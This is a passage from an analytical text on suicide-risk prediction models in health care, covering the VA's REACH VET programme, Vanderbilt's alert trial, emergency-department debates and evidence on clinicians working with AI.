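Letting the clinician cancel the model's flags raises the predictive value from 17% to 35%, but discards half of the model's correct warnings. Acting on a warning from either the model or the clinician finds 48 more patients who will attempt suicide than the model finds alone, but it adds about 1,815 false alarms, or 38 for each extra patient found.

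That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to detention. Even under the stricter rule, about two in three flagged patients would not make an attempt, so agreement between the model and the clinician is weak grounds for detaining someone.

### Why the errors overlap

The score and the clinician's assessment are rarely independent, because clinicians write the records that the models use. The strongest predictors in published models include psychiatric diagnoses, mental-health treatment and previous self-harm, which clinicians also ask about. The model and the clinician are therefore both likely to identify risk in a patient with a long psychiatric history, and to miss it in a patient with no history who denies any problems. The clinician's assessment is even less independent if they have already seen the score.

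The sensitivity of the "either" rule equals the model's sensitivity plus the clinician's, minus the sensitivity of the "both" rule. In the example, the sensitivities of the two rules therefore add up to 110%, and each depends on how much the patients detected by the model and the clinician overlap. If their errors are independent, the sensitivity is 30% for "both" and 80% for "either". If the clinician recognised only patients whom the model had also flagged, the figures would be 50% and 60%, and the "either" rule would find nobody whom the model alone had missed. With as little overlap as possible, they would be 10% and 100%. A hospital therefore can't choose between the two arrangements if it knows only how accurate the model and the clinician are separately.

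A health service can find out whether a model and a clinician measure the same risk by following the patients about whom they disagree. If both measure the same risk, patients flagged by only one should make fewer suicide attempts than patients flagged by both. If patients flagged only by the model, or only by the clinician, make just as many attempts, whichever flagged them is detecting something that the other misses. Few health services can do this, because clinicians seldom record their overall judgement in a form comparable with a score.

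The indirect evidence is mixed. In seven American health systems, researchers supplemented a model based on records with patients' answers to a question about suicidal thoughts. The answers made no difference to predictions for patients in specialist mental-health care and only a slight difference in primary care. At Vanderbilt, however, face-to-face screening and a model together predicted suicide attempts better than either did alone.

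### How REACH VET works

The REACH VET program, which the Department of Veterans Affairs introduced across its hospitals in 2017, uses both arrangements, one after the other. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the steps.

Once a month, staff run the model on the records of everyone who has used the VA's health service in the past two years, about six million people. Until its revision in 2025, the model used 61 variables, including earlier suicide attempts and mental-health diagnoses. The dashboard lists the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each medical facility. At the seven facilities that GAO visited remotely, the lists for June 2021 had between 16 and 46 names. Because the cut-off depends on how patients rank within their facility, a score that puts a veteran on the list at one facility could be too low at another.

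A coordinator at each facility has a week to open the list, choose a clinician for each newly listed veteran and notify that clinician. If the veteran is already in mental-health treatment, the job goes to the clinician providing that treatment. Otherwise it usually goes to a primary care clinician or the mental-health staff.

The clinician has another week to read the veteran's record and look for gaps in care, such as missed appointments or the lack of a specialist service that might help. The clinician then contacts the veteran, explains that the records indicate a raised risk, discusses what might help and writes a note. VA guidance recommends certain steps, such as a safety plan, but does not require any particular treatment. Nextgov reports that the veteran can refuse.

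Many clinicians were reluctant to mention the model. At one facility early in the programme, only 7% told the veteran about the statistical risk, and the VA responded with sample scripts and training videos. The reluctance may have been misplaced. In a survey of veterans on a psychiatric ward, 78% disagreed that they would feel hopeless after such a conversation, although they were reacting to a written example rather than a real call.

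When a veteran's name first appears, the clinician must try to contact the veteran, even if the clinician disagrees with the score. VA staff also screen patients for suicidal thoughts at least once a year and can put their own high-risk flag on a record. A veteran can therefore get extra attention because of either the score or a staff flag, as in the parallel arrangement.

If a veteran is listed again the next month, the clinician instead reviews the record and decides whether another call is worthwhile, as in the series arrangement. Of the 351,234 listings that GAO counted between February 2017 and June 2021, 72% were repeats, and more than 1,400 veterans appeared over 20 times.

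This discretion is sensible, because nobody would want the same call every month. But the clinician has to write a note only if the veteran's care should change, so an auditor who finds no note cannot tell whether the clinician reconsidered the case or ignored the message.

### Whom the list finds

GAO found that 76% of the 98,814 veterans on the lists had no high-risk flag from a clinician beforehand. Officials at all seven facilities nevertheless said they already knew most of the veterans on their lists, because those veterans were in treatment. A clinician can know a patient well without flagging the record as high risk, so the 76% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the model finds people whom clinicians overlook. Clinicians later flagged only 6% of the listed veterans, so they were either unpersuaded by the model or content to help without a flag.

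The VA's unpublished evaluations suggested that the model mostly picks people who already receive the most intensive mental-health care. One official thought it helped most with newly diagnosed cancer patients, who were often in hospital but had no contact with mental-health staff. VA officials have proposed combining the score with signs that a veteran is dropping out of treatment, which would direct calls to people nobody else is calling.

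*Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a 2026 presentation by McCarthy, a VA researcher, reports that clinicians tried to contact 43% of listed veterans in March 2017 and 99% in September 2021, when 89% of the attempts succeeded. But in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, some suicide prevention coordinators said that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep pursuing veterans who did not respond.

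### Whether the outreach helped

Simply comparing veterans before and after listing would make REACH VET look more effective than it is. Recent suicide attempts and hospital stays raise the score, so the model tends to select people when they are doing worst, and many of them would have improved anyway. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, addressed this by combining three comparisons among 173,313 veterans. They compared the six months before listing with the six months after, listed veterans with others just below the cut-off, and both groups with similar veterans from before the programme existed.

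The share of listed veterans with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points after listing, compared with 4 points among those just below the cut-off. In the earlier period, the falls were 7 and 3 points respectively. The programme's apparent effect is the part of the 10-point fall that these other changes don't explain, which is (10 − 4) − (7 − 3) = 2 points.

Adjusting for age and sex increased the estimate to 5 points, the figure later accounts usually quote. This more than doubled the effect, which is surprising for two variables, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Listed veterans also missed fewer appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan.

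Seyedsalehi and Fazel wrote in 2024 that they knew of no evidence on patient outcomes for any suicide prediction model. The VA study comes closer to providing it, but it tested the score and the outreach together, so it can't show whether the VA would have done just as well by calling the same number of veterans chosen by their clinicians.

Neither of the VA's evaluations detected a reduction in suicides. McCarthy and colleagues had about 146,000 observations with a known cause of death and would have needed about 431,000 to detect a 10% reduction. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) used 266,246 observations and followed veterans for up to two years. Its two-year estimate was an 8% lower suicide rate, with a confidence interval from 32% lower to 24% higher. The programme might save a substantial number of the people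 it lists, or none. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year.

The list is also too short to have much effect on the total number of suicides. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, recalculated the 61-variable model's scores for five months of 2018. On average, 179 VA patients died by suicide each month, and only 3.4 of them were on the list of the 6,276 patients whom the model ranked highest. Even if outreach had prevented every suicide among the listed patients, about 176 other patients would still have died each month.

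The results were better for attempts and deaths combined. About 5.2% of the listed veterans attempted or died by suicide within 30 days, which amply justifies a phone call, but 85.5% of these attempts and deaths were among people not on the list. Some calls may have prevented attempts, which would make the model look less accurate than it was, but Harris and colleagues think this effect was small.

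These figures are a strong argument for letting clinicians flag patients themselves. If clinicians assessed only the patients the model flagged at the VA's cut-off, almost none of those who died would have been assessed. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who reduced the original model from 381 variables to 61, told Government Executive that a different model, applied to recently hospitalised veterans, would find three times as many of those who die by suicide for the same money and effort.

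### The women the model missed

The non-profit Disabled American Veterans warned in March 2024 that REACH VET used male veterans as its baseline and ignored military sexual trauma, as Government Executive (2024) reported. Two months later, The Fuller Project's investigation *Artificial Intelligence* found that the model gave extra weight to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no equivalent group of women. The model also left out violence by a partner. The VA already had data on military sexual trauma from its screening programme, in which about one in three women and one in 50 men report having experienced it.

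Matthew Miller, then the VA's head of suicide prevention, replied that the agency had considered military sexual trauma but found other variables more predictive. That may well be true, but it does not answer the criticism. More than 90% of the patients in the VA's evaluations were men, and male veterans have a higher suicide rate than female veterans. A variable that matters mainly to women can therefore add very little to the model's overall accuracy, even if it would greatly improve predictions for women. A list of fixed length makes this worse, because every woman added to it displaces someone else.

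The critics' figures do not show how many women the model should have flagged but did not. Women made up 7% of the listed veterans in the 2021 evaluation, but whether that share was fair depends on how many of the highest-risk patients were women. The VA would have to publish the model's sensitivity separately for women and men to settle this. The Fuller Project asked for data on the flagged veterans, but the VA declined to provide it without a freedom of information request.

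The VA introduced a revised model, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. The Military.com article *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* reports that the new model includes military sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Because recorded suicide rates differ widely between racial groups in the United States, a model that uses race gives lower scores to some groups that already get worse care, but removing race may make its predictions less accurate.

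Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarises the new model. Its developers used 650 predictors and the records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. The summary reports that the model identifies cases better and has "equitable performance across demographic groups", but it gives no figures. The data end before the sharp rise in suicides among female veterans between 2020 and 2021, which was one reason for the criticism. Both evaluations of the outreach programme concern the old model, so the new model's effect on attempts and deaths is unknown.

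### An alert during the visit

Vanderbilt's model, VSAIL (Vanderbilt Suicide Attempt and Ideation Likelihood), shows its warning to a clinician who is about to see the patient. In the neurology trial by Walsh and colleagues, the software randomly showed either a pop-up alert or a passive message in the side panel. Clinicians who hovered over the passive message saw the same window and options as in the pop-up. Those who dismissed the pop-up could still find the message in the panel.

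The pop-up led to more decisions to assess suicide risk (42% of visits against 4%) and more documented assessments (22% against 4%). The neurologists who helped design the alerts had asked for the passive version so that they could return to it when they were ready to act, but they rarely did.

In the previous year, when the same clinics had no alert, clinicians documented an assessment in 7.7% of visits by patients with similar scores. The passive message therefore seems to have had no benefit, although the patients and staff were not exactly the same in both years.

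This is a series arrangement, but clinicians cancelled most of the flags without doing the assessment meant to justify cancelling them. In the worked example, requiring both warnings gave 30% sensitivity because the clinician assessed every flagged patient. If clinicians assess only 42% of flagged patients, and those patients are no more likely than the rest to make an attempt, sensitivity drops to about 13%. With the passive message, it would be about 1%. Getting clinicians to respond to flags could matter more than improving the model.

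The trial measured screening and was far too small to show whether screening prevented any suicide attempts. Neither group had a recorded attempt within 30 days. If the model's probabilities had been accurate, at least 11 of the 561 patients would have been expected to attempt suicide. Some patients may have gone to other hospitals after an attempt, but the model probably overestimated the risk among neurology patients. The clinicians who dismissed its alerts may have been right about these patients more often than the response rate suggests.

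### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see many irrelevant alerts start to dismiss them without reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. Suicide alerts are especially likely to cause it because the outcome is rare. Even if a 2% risk is accurate, 49 of every 50 patients with that score will not make an attempt within the month, so a clinician who dismisses every alert will almost always seem to have been right.

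The model limited interruptions by flagging only 8% of the 7,732 clinic visits. This meant four to six prompts a day, compared with about 60 if every patient had been asked. But the 71 clinicians in the trial saw an average of only four pop-ups each over six months, so the trial barely tested alert fatigue. The 42% response rate could fall considerably if clinicians saw several alerts every shift.

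REACH VET avoids much of this problem because its warning does not arrive while the clinician is seeing a patient about something else. A coordinator assigns each case to a named clinician with a deadline, and managers can see who has missed it. The share of listed veterans whom clinicians tried to contact rose to 99%, probably more because of these arrangements than because of the model's quality. But REACH VET requires dedicated staff at every hospital, and it is too slow for an emergency. Denise would have been home for weeks before her name appeared on a monthly list.

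### Should emergency departments have to use a score?

In May 2026, psychiatry trainees at a national competition in the United States debated whether accrediting bodies should require emergency departments to use AI to sort patients by suicide risk. No accrediting body has adopted such a rule. Psychiatric Times' *Requiring AI-Driven Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings* (2026) sets out both sides.

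Supporters point out that emergency clinicians' own ratings in Bentley's study were only a little better than chance, while a model did clearly better. They see the score as a safety net, like an air traffic controller's radar. They also say a model would review the whole chart, which clinicians are supposed to do and often claim to have done. They argue that a hospital can audit a model for bias and correct it more easily than it can change the habits of hundreds of clinicians. They also expect a requirement to push hospitals to replace outdated record systems.

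The model in Bentley's study relied on answers from clinicians' structured interviews, which makes the argument from the study weaker than it looks. A hospital that bought a model and skipped the interviews would not get the same accuracy. The study supports a more modest requirement that clinicians still interview patients, asking each one the same questions, and let software combine the answers.

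Opponents reply that most of the research is poor and that false alarms do more harm in an emergency department than elsewhere. They calculate that a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of only 8.3% if 1% of patients had the outcome. At the 2.4% base rate in Bentley's emergency departments, that value would be about 18%. But all of Bentley's patients had received a suicide risk assessment. If the requirement also covered patients who came in for unrelated reasons, such as a broken wrist, the base rate would be lower and there would be more false alarms.

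Two of the opponents' other figures do not support their case. Psychiatric Times repeats a claim that AI invents information "up to 94% of the time", but the source is a test of how AI search engines cite news articles. A model that adds up weighted facts from a health record does not invent text, though it can be wrong if the record is wrong. The article also states that clinicians begin to click through mandatory warnings within 30 days, citing a 2017 paper on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system. That paper is relevant to the general problem but did not test suicide scores in emergency care.

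Their best argument is that REACH VET, which supporters cite as proof that such models work, informs a different kind of decision. A veteran on the VA's list gets a phone call within two weeks, from a clinician who often knows them, and may refuse the care offered. An emergency physician has a few hours to choose between discharge, a voluntary bed and an emergency hold. Evidence that outreach may reduce suicide attempts is of little use in judging whether a score improves that choice.

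The opponents are right that randomised trials in emergency departments should come before any requirement, because once every accredited hospital has to use a score, researchers will find it much harder to set up a comparison group without one. The trial's designers would also have to decide whether the clinician may cancel a flag and what should follow one, which the debate motion left open. A false alarm would take a few minutes of Denise's time if a high score guaranteed her a safety plan and a call the next morning, but it could lead to her losing her liberty if a high score put pressure on the psychiatrist to hold her overnight.

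## Why the final decision is left to a clinician, and the case against

Software may predict suicide attempts better than Denise's psychiatrist, so it is reasonable to ask why the hospital leaves the decision to him. Some of the usual reasons hold only if clinicians correct the software's mistakes, while others would apply even if the software were more accurate than any psychiatrist.

### What the human is there to do

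Lawmakers often require a human in the loop without specifying what that person should achieve. Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish nine purposes that person can serve in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). The table shows how each applies to an assessment like Denise's.

| Purpose | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catches errors and bias, and adjusts the output to the individual case | Notices that the score leaves out the text message |
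| Resilience | Takes over when the system fails | Assesses patients while the record system is down |
| Justification | Gives reasons for the decision | Tells Denise why she can't go home yet |
| Dignity | Treats the patient as a person, not a set of data | Listens to her account before deciding |
| Accountability | Answers for the result | Defends the decision in court |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about automation | Signs a form that nobody reads |
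| Friction | Slows the process down | Delays a detention until someone has seen her |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | Stays on the payroll |
| Interface | Connects the software with the people it affects | Enters her answers and explains the result |

Most of these purposes have little to do with accuracy. A psychiatrist who doesn't make the prediction more accurate could still explain the decision and take responsibility for it. But if a hospital relies on the psychiatrist to catch errors, it should check that this happens.

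Human review can reduce errors but still leave far too many. Crootof and colleagues describe software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those that someone had reviewed. Crootof and colleagues warn against assuming that a person will supply whatever a machine lacks, because adding a person creates new problems.

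### What the record leaves out

A model can miss facts like Denise's text message in any area of medicine. Crootof and colleagues describe software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, which is misleading if the patient is a Jehovah's Witness. In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026), the physician Lee Schwamm says that AI can only work with the data somebody gives it about the patient.

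In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula.

Meehl's book is nevertheless the classic case against relying on clinicians. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in almost all of them. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, although many individual comparisons were close to a tie. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, even though that is where they might expect to learn the unusual facts that a formula would miss.

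A formula weighs the same facts the same way every time, while a clinician may weigh them differently when tired or when remembering a recent case. Clinicians who are allowed to override a formula whenever a patient seems exceptional tend to find too many exceptions. Bentley's study is consistent with this, because models combined clinicians' recorded answers better than the clinicians did.

Software may also learn to collect the missing facts itself. *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, cites research in which older models' diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% to 63% in some cases when they had to interview the patient. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that in 159 more recent simulated encounters, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care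 physicians. Simulated patients are easier to interview than someone who fears being detained, but it would be unwise to defend the psychiatrist's role by assuming that software will never learn to ask for the missing facts.

The part of the argument that holds up supports letting clinicians override a score when they can name a relevant fact that the model lacked, such as Denise giving away her dog. A general impression that she seems fine is a much weaker reason, because it may rest on the same history that the model has already weighed more consistently.

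### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A strong predictor may not be a cause. A recent psychiatric admission raises the score in the models that Yu and colleagues tested, but the admission is mostly a sign of how ill the patient was, and refusing to admit patients would not make them safer. Denise's psychiatrist can ask her what has changed since she lost her job, whether she is sleeping, and whether she has pills at home. Unlike a score of 20%, her answers may suggest something to do tonight.

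However, clinicians often don't know which treatment will work either. Andrea Cipriani, a psychiatrist who led a trial of software for choosing antidepressants, says prescribing has "relied on trial and error" (University of Oxford, *Digital tool personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*, 2026). Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that research on genetic tests and brain scans found no reproducible predictors of how patients respond to particular drugs.

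Developers can also build software to compare treatments instead of predicting risk. If randomised trials show which patients benefit from which treatment, a program can use those results at least as consistently as a psychiatrist can. The distinction between prediction and cause is a good reason for both psychiatrists and software not to treat a risk score as a treatment recommendation, for example by admitting every high-scoring patient. But it does not justify leaving the decision to clinicians permanently.

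### How values set the threshold

Even a perfectly calibrated probability does not determine what to do, because the decision also depends on how much an intervention helps patients who need it and how much it harms those who don't.

Let *p* be the probability that a patient will attempt suicide if nobody intervenes. Let *B* be the benefit of intervening for a patient who would otherwise make an attempt, and *C* the harm of intervening for a patient who would not. Across many patients with the same score, the average benefit is *p* × *B* and the average harm is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Intervening does more good than harm when

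*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Offering safety planning takes some of the patient's time and may cause a little embarrassment, so suppose *B* is 100 times *C*. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. Involuntary admission takes away the patient's liberty and may lead them to lose their job or their trust in doctors. If *B* is only twice *C*, the threshold is 1 ÷ 3, or about 33%.

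Now suppose that Denise's risk is 20%, the predictive value of a flag in the earlier worked example for emergency patients.

| Response | *B* relative to *C* | Threshold | Average result at a 20% risk, in units of *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of safety planning | 100 | 1% | (0.2 × 100) − 0.8 = +19.2 |
| Involuntary admission | 2 | 33% | (0.2 × 2) − 0.8 = −0.4 |

Even if the model is accurate, Denise's score justifies offering her a safety plan but not detaining her.

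By the same formula, a threshold of *t* implies that *B* is (1 − *t*) ÷ *t* times *C*. Vanderbilt's 2% cut-off for an alert makes sense if assessing a patient who needs it does at least 49 times as much good as an unnecessary assessment does harm, which is plausible. A hospital that detained everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would be treating the good done by one justified detention as equal to the harm done by four needless ones. Anyone who chooses a cut-off makes a judgement of this kind, even if they choose it to keep the number of alerts manageable.

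*B* depends on how well the intervention works as well as on the value of a life. If admission prevented half as many attempts as the hospital assumed, *B* would roughly equal *C*, and the threshold for detaining Denise would rise from 33% to 50%. Evidence about treatment can therefore change the decision as much as a better prediction can.

None of this shows that the psychiatrist should be the one to weigh *B* against *C*. A legislature or a hospital could set the values publicly and have software apply them to everyone. One advantage is that Denise's liberty would depend less on who is on duty. A psychiatrist who fears a lawsuit may give far more weight to a missed suicide than to a needless detention, and never record that weighting.

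A fixed ratio would be too crude, though, because the benefits and harms differ between patients, which is the reason Seyedsalehi and Fazel give against a single cut-off. Another detention might do unusual harm to a patient whom staff once restrained violently. A clinician can take account of such differences, and so could software that asked about them. The Oxford-led tool, PETRUSHKA, already does this for antidepressants. According to ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation*, it ranks the drugs by predicted efficacy and tolerability, then adjusts the ranking according to how much the patient minds sedation, stomach trouble or sexual side effects.

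Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, point out that developers build value judgements into a tool's thresholds during design, and that feedback collected after launch comes too late to correct them. They want patients involved from the start, which seems right and suggests that the values argument favours patients at least as much as clinicians. Denise should have the main say over which side effects she will accept. For detention, where the law may override her wishes, the public should set the limits and the psychiatrist should apply them to her case.

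### Reasons and a hearing

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for focusing on the professional who uses the software. Ji asks whether the person affected can still "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. If the psychiatrist wants to detain Denise, she is entitled to know why, and to reply that he has misread the message to her sister.

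Crootof and colleagues argue that people are more likely to accept a decision as legitimate if they can give their own account and answer the case against them. They cite a study in which participants saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. However, the source of the data mattered much more to them than whether a human or a machine decided.

A clinician's explanation may be a story constructed after the decision. A language model can also produce fluent reasons, and patients can talk to it for longer than to an emergency psychiatrist. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues add that doctors prescribed aspirin for years without fully understanding how it worked. They suggest that a tool nobody can explain may still be acceptable if it leads to good outcomes and fits the patient's values. They limit this argument to trust and patients' experience, because explanations also help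 people audit a tool and contest its output.

The comparison with aspirin works for treatments that patients can refuse. Denise can't refuse an emergency hold, so good average results are not enough. She needs to know which facts the hospital is relying on and to give her side to someone who can change the decision. A psychiatrist who reads out a score and says he can't change the decision doesn't give her that. He is serving as what Crootof and colleagues call an interface, though Denise may think he is deciding.

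A hospital could in theory let software reverse a detention after a patient appeals. Whether society should allow this is a moral and political question that can't be settled by measuring the software's accuracy. This is the best argument for keeping a person in charge of involuntary admission, but it is much weaker when the decision is whether to offer safety planning or which of two antidepressants to prescribe.

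### Someone to answer for the decision

If Denise goes home and dies, her sister will want somebody to explain what happened. Crootof and colleagues think it may be fair to hold the human in the loop responsible under conditions such as having enough time and real authority. Duke Health sets much the same conditions for useful oversight. A psychiatrist who works under them can't blame the software for the decision.

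Hospitals don't always provide them. When they don't, a clinician can become what Crootof and colleagues, using terms from earlier research, call a "liability sponge" or a "moral crumple zone". A liability sponge is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. A moral crumple zone is a person whose blame protects the system and the people who designed or bought it, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns against making scapegoats of overseers, because many failures result from technical choices outside their control.

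According to Crootof and colleagues, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look legitimate without fixing it, and that governments should put institutions in charge of oversight instead of individuals. A hospital that buys a badly calibrated suicide-risk model might feel reassured because a psychiatrist reviews each score, even though the psychiatrist cannot detect the calibration error from one patient.

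The natural reply is to divide responsibility according to what each party controlled. The developer should answer for defects in the model, the hospital for buying it and setting the threshold, and the psychiatrist for what he could reasonably have found out and done that night. This is fairer than blaming him for everything, but it weakens the case for having him there. A hospital can answer for an automated decision too, so accountability is a reason to keep a clinician only where the clinician's own conduct can affect the result.

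### Whether clinicians and AI do better together

A clinician working with AI may not do better than either would alone, although many people expect this. The best-known evidence comes from general medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored both their reasoning and their final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

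The trial took place in late 2023, so it is out of date as a test of what AI can do. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the researchers had carefully developed the prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians had no special training and had to write their own. The low score for physicians with GPT-4 could partly reflect poor use of a new tool, which might improve with practice.

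A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a different way for clinicians and AI to work together. Its 70 clinicians worked with a language model that made its own assessment, then wrote a summary comparing its view with the clinician's. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference between its score and those of the two groups that worked with it was not statistically significant. Clinicians working with the AI did far better than in the result with GPT-4, but there is no sign that they improved on the AI.

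Other studies do find such an improvement. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, got the best results from groups that combined physicians and language models. *Human-AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2025 study in The Lancet Digital Health in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. As with suicide-risk scores, these gains depend on the physicians and the models making different mistakes.

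The averages across many experiments are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI in many fields. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The team's 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23.

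The second comparison in *AutoAnalysis* is less certain than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came with a test of the AI alone. AI agents did most of the paper searching and data extraction, with small human checks, and the results varied widely between experiments.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a decision task from the 2024 analysis in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people using it 69%, and people alone 55%. The people were worse than the AI at the task and also poor at judging when to trust it. In psychiatry, Jacobs and colleagues found that wrong AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants.

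Reviews limited to medicine reach similar conclusions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely perform as well as their combined strengths would allow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten suitable studies of clinicians working with language models. Using the models raised combined scores for diagnosis and management by about five percentage points, but that figure came from two studies. The likely range for a new setting ran from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so a hospital could learn very little from it about how the models would affect its own clinicians' performance.

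These findings undermine the assumption that a human always makes a decision safer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes more narrowly that people have repeatedly made results worse on decision tasks where the AI was already stronger and researchers could check the answers, unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

Denise's case is harder to check. If the psychiatrist detains her and she survives, nobody will know whether she would have survived at home. Researchers can still compare two policies across thousands of patients, so this uncertainty doesn't excuse psychiatrists from measurement. But a high score on written cases with known diagnoses is only indirect evidence about who should decide whether to detain someone.

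### Trials with a clinician in charge

The largest success for AI under clinicians' control has been in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI had reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

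AI doesn't help radiologists with every kind of scan. Lyu and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, and found that AI assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' overall performance.

In psychiatry, the best evidence concerns antidepressants. Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, tested the ten-treatment model described earlier, which had an AUC of 0.65. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians in Canada and the United States to two groups. Both groups received training on treatment guidelines and regular questionnaire results from their patients. One group also had software that applied the guidelines at each visit. When the clinician was choosing a first treatment, the software ranked eight drugs and two combinations by the patient's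 estimated chance of remission on each. Clinicians could choose any treatment.

Twelve of the 42 patients in the software group were in remission when they left the 12-week study, compared with none of the 19 in the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but by the test the trial used, it would not have been if two control patients had been in remission. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about that many, a remission rate of about 10%.

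The trial also can't separate the AI's contribution from that of the rest of the software. Two-thirds of the clinicians opened the AI's predictions at the first visit and almost none did later, as the designers intended. Most kept using the guideline module for several weeks. The model tended to favour the drug escitalopram for most patients. The trial ended early for lack of money, and many of its authors worked for or held shares in Aifred Health, which developed the software. The pilot is encouraging, but researchers without a stake in the company should repeat it.

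Psychiatric Times reports that the much larger PETRUSHKA trial randomly assigned 520 adults with depression, at 47 sites in three countries, to usual prescribing or to the PETRUSHKA tool. The clinician and patient use the tool together, which takes about three minutes. After eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27% in the usual-care group.

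Patients can stay on a drug without recovering. PETRUSHKA patients also had milder depression after 24 weeks, scoring 7.1 on a 27-point scale against 9.2 for usual care, but about half of the participants had no score by then. Patients and clinicians knew who was using the tool, which may have influenced whether patients kept taking their pills. Even so, PETRUSHKA is the best example in psychiatry of the arrangement that the values argument supports, in which software estimates the effects of each drug, the patient decides which side effects matter, and a clinician goes through the options with them.

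These three trials compared clinicians who had software with clinicians who didn't. None of them tested the software on its own, so they can't show that the clinician was necessary. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a small study from intensive care, did include that comparison. In it, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of physician-revised AI drafts would get a high rating, compared with 65% of explanations by physicians alone and 53% by AI alone. But writing a sensitive explanation is different from making a prediction, and a physician can improve a draft by editing it without having to guess whether the software is right.

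### The case for letting software decide

In August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone would probably soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians used AI, in five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. In the extract posted by the investment firm Khosla Ventures, they reject the American College of Physicians' view that AI should be limited to a supporting role. According to epocrates, they cite a model that ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 16% of a subset of those cases.

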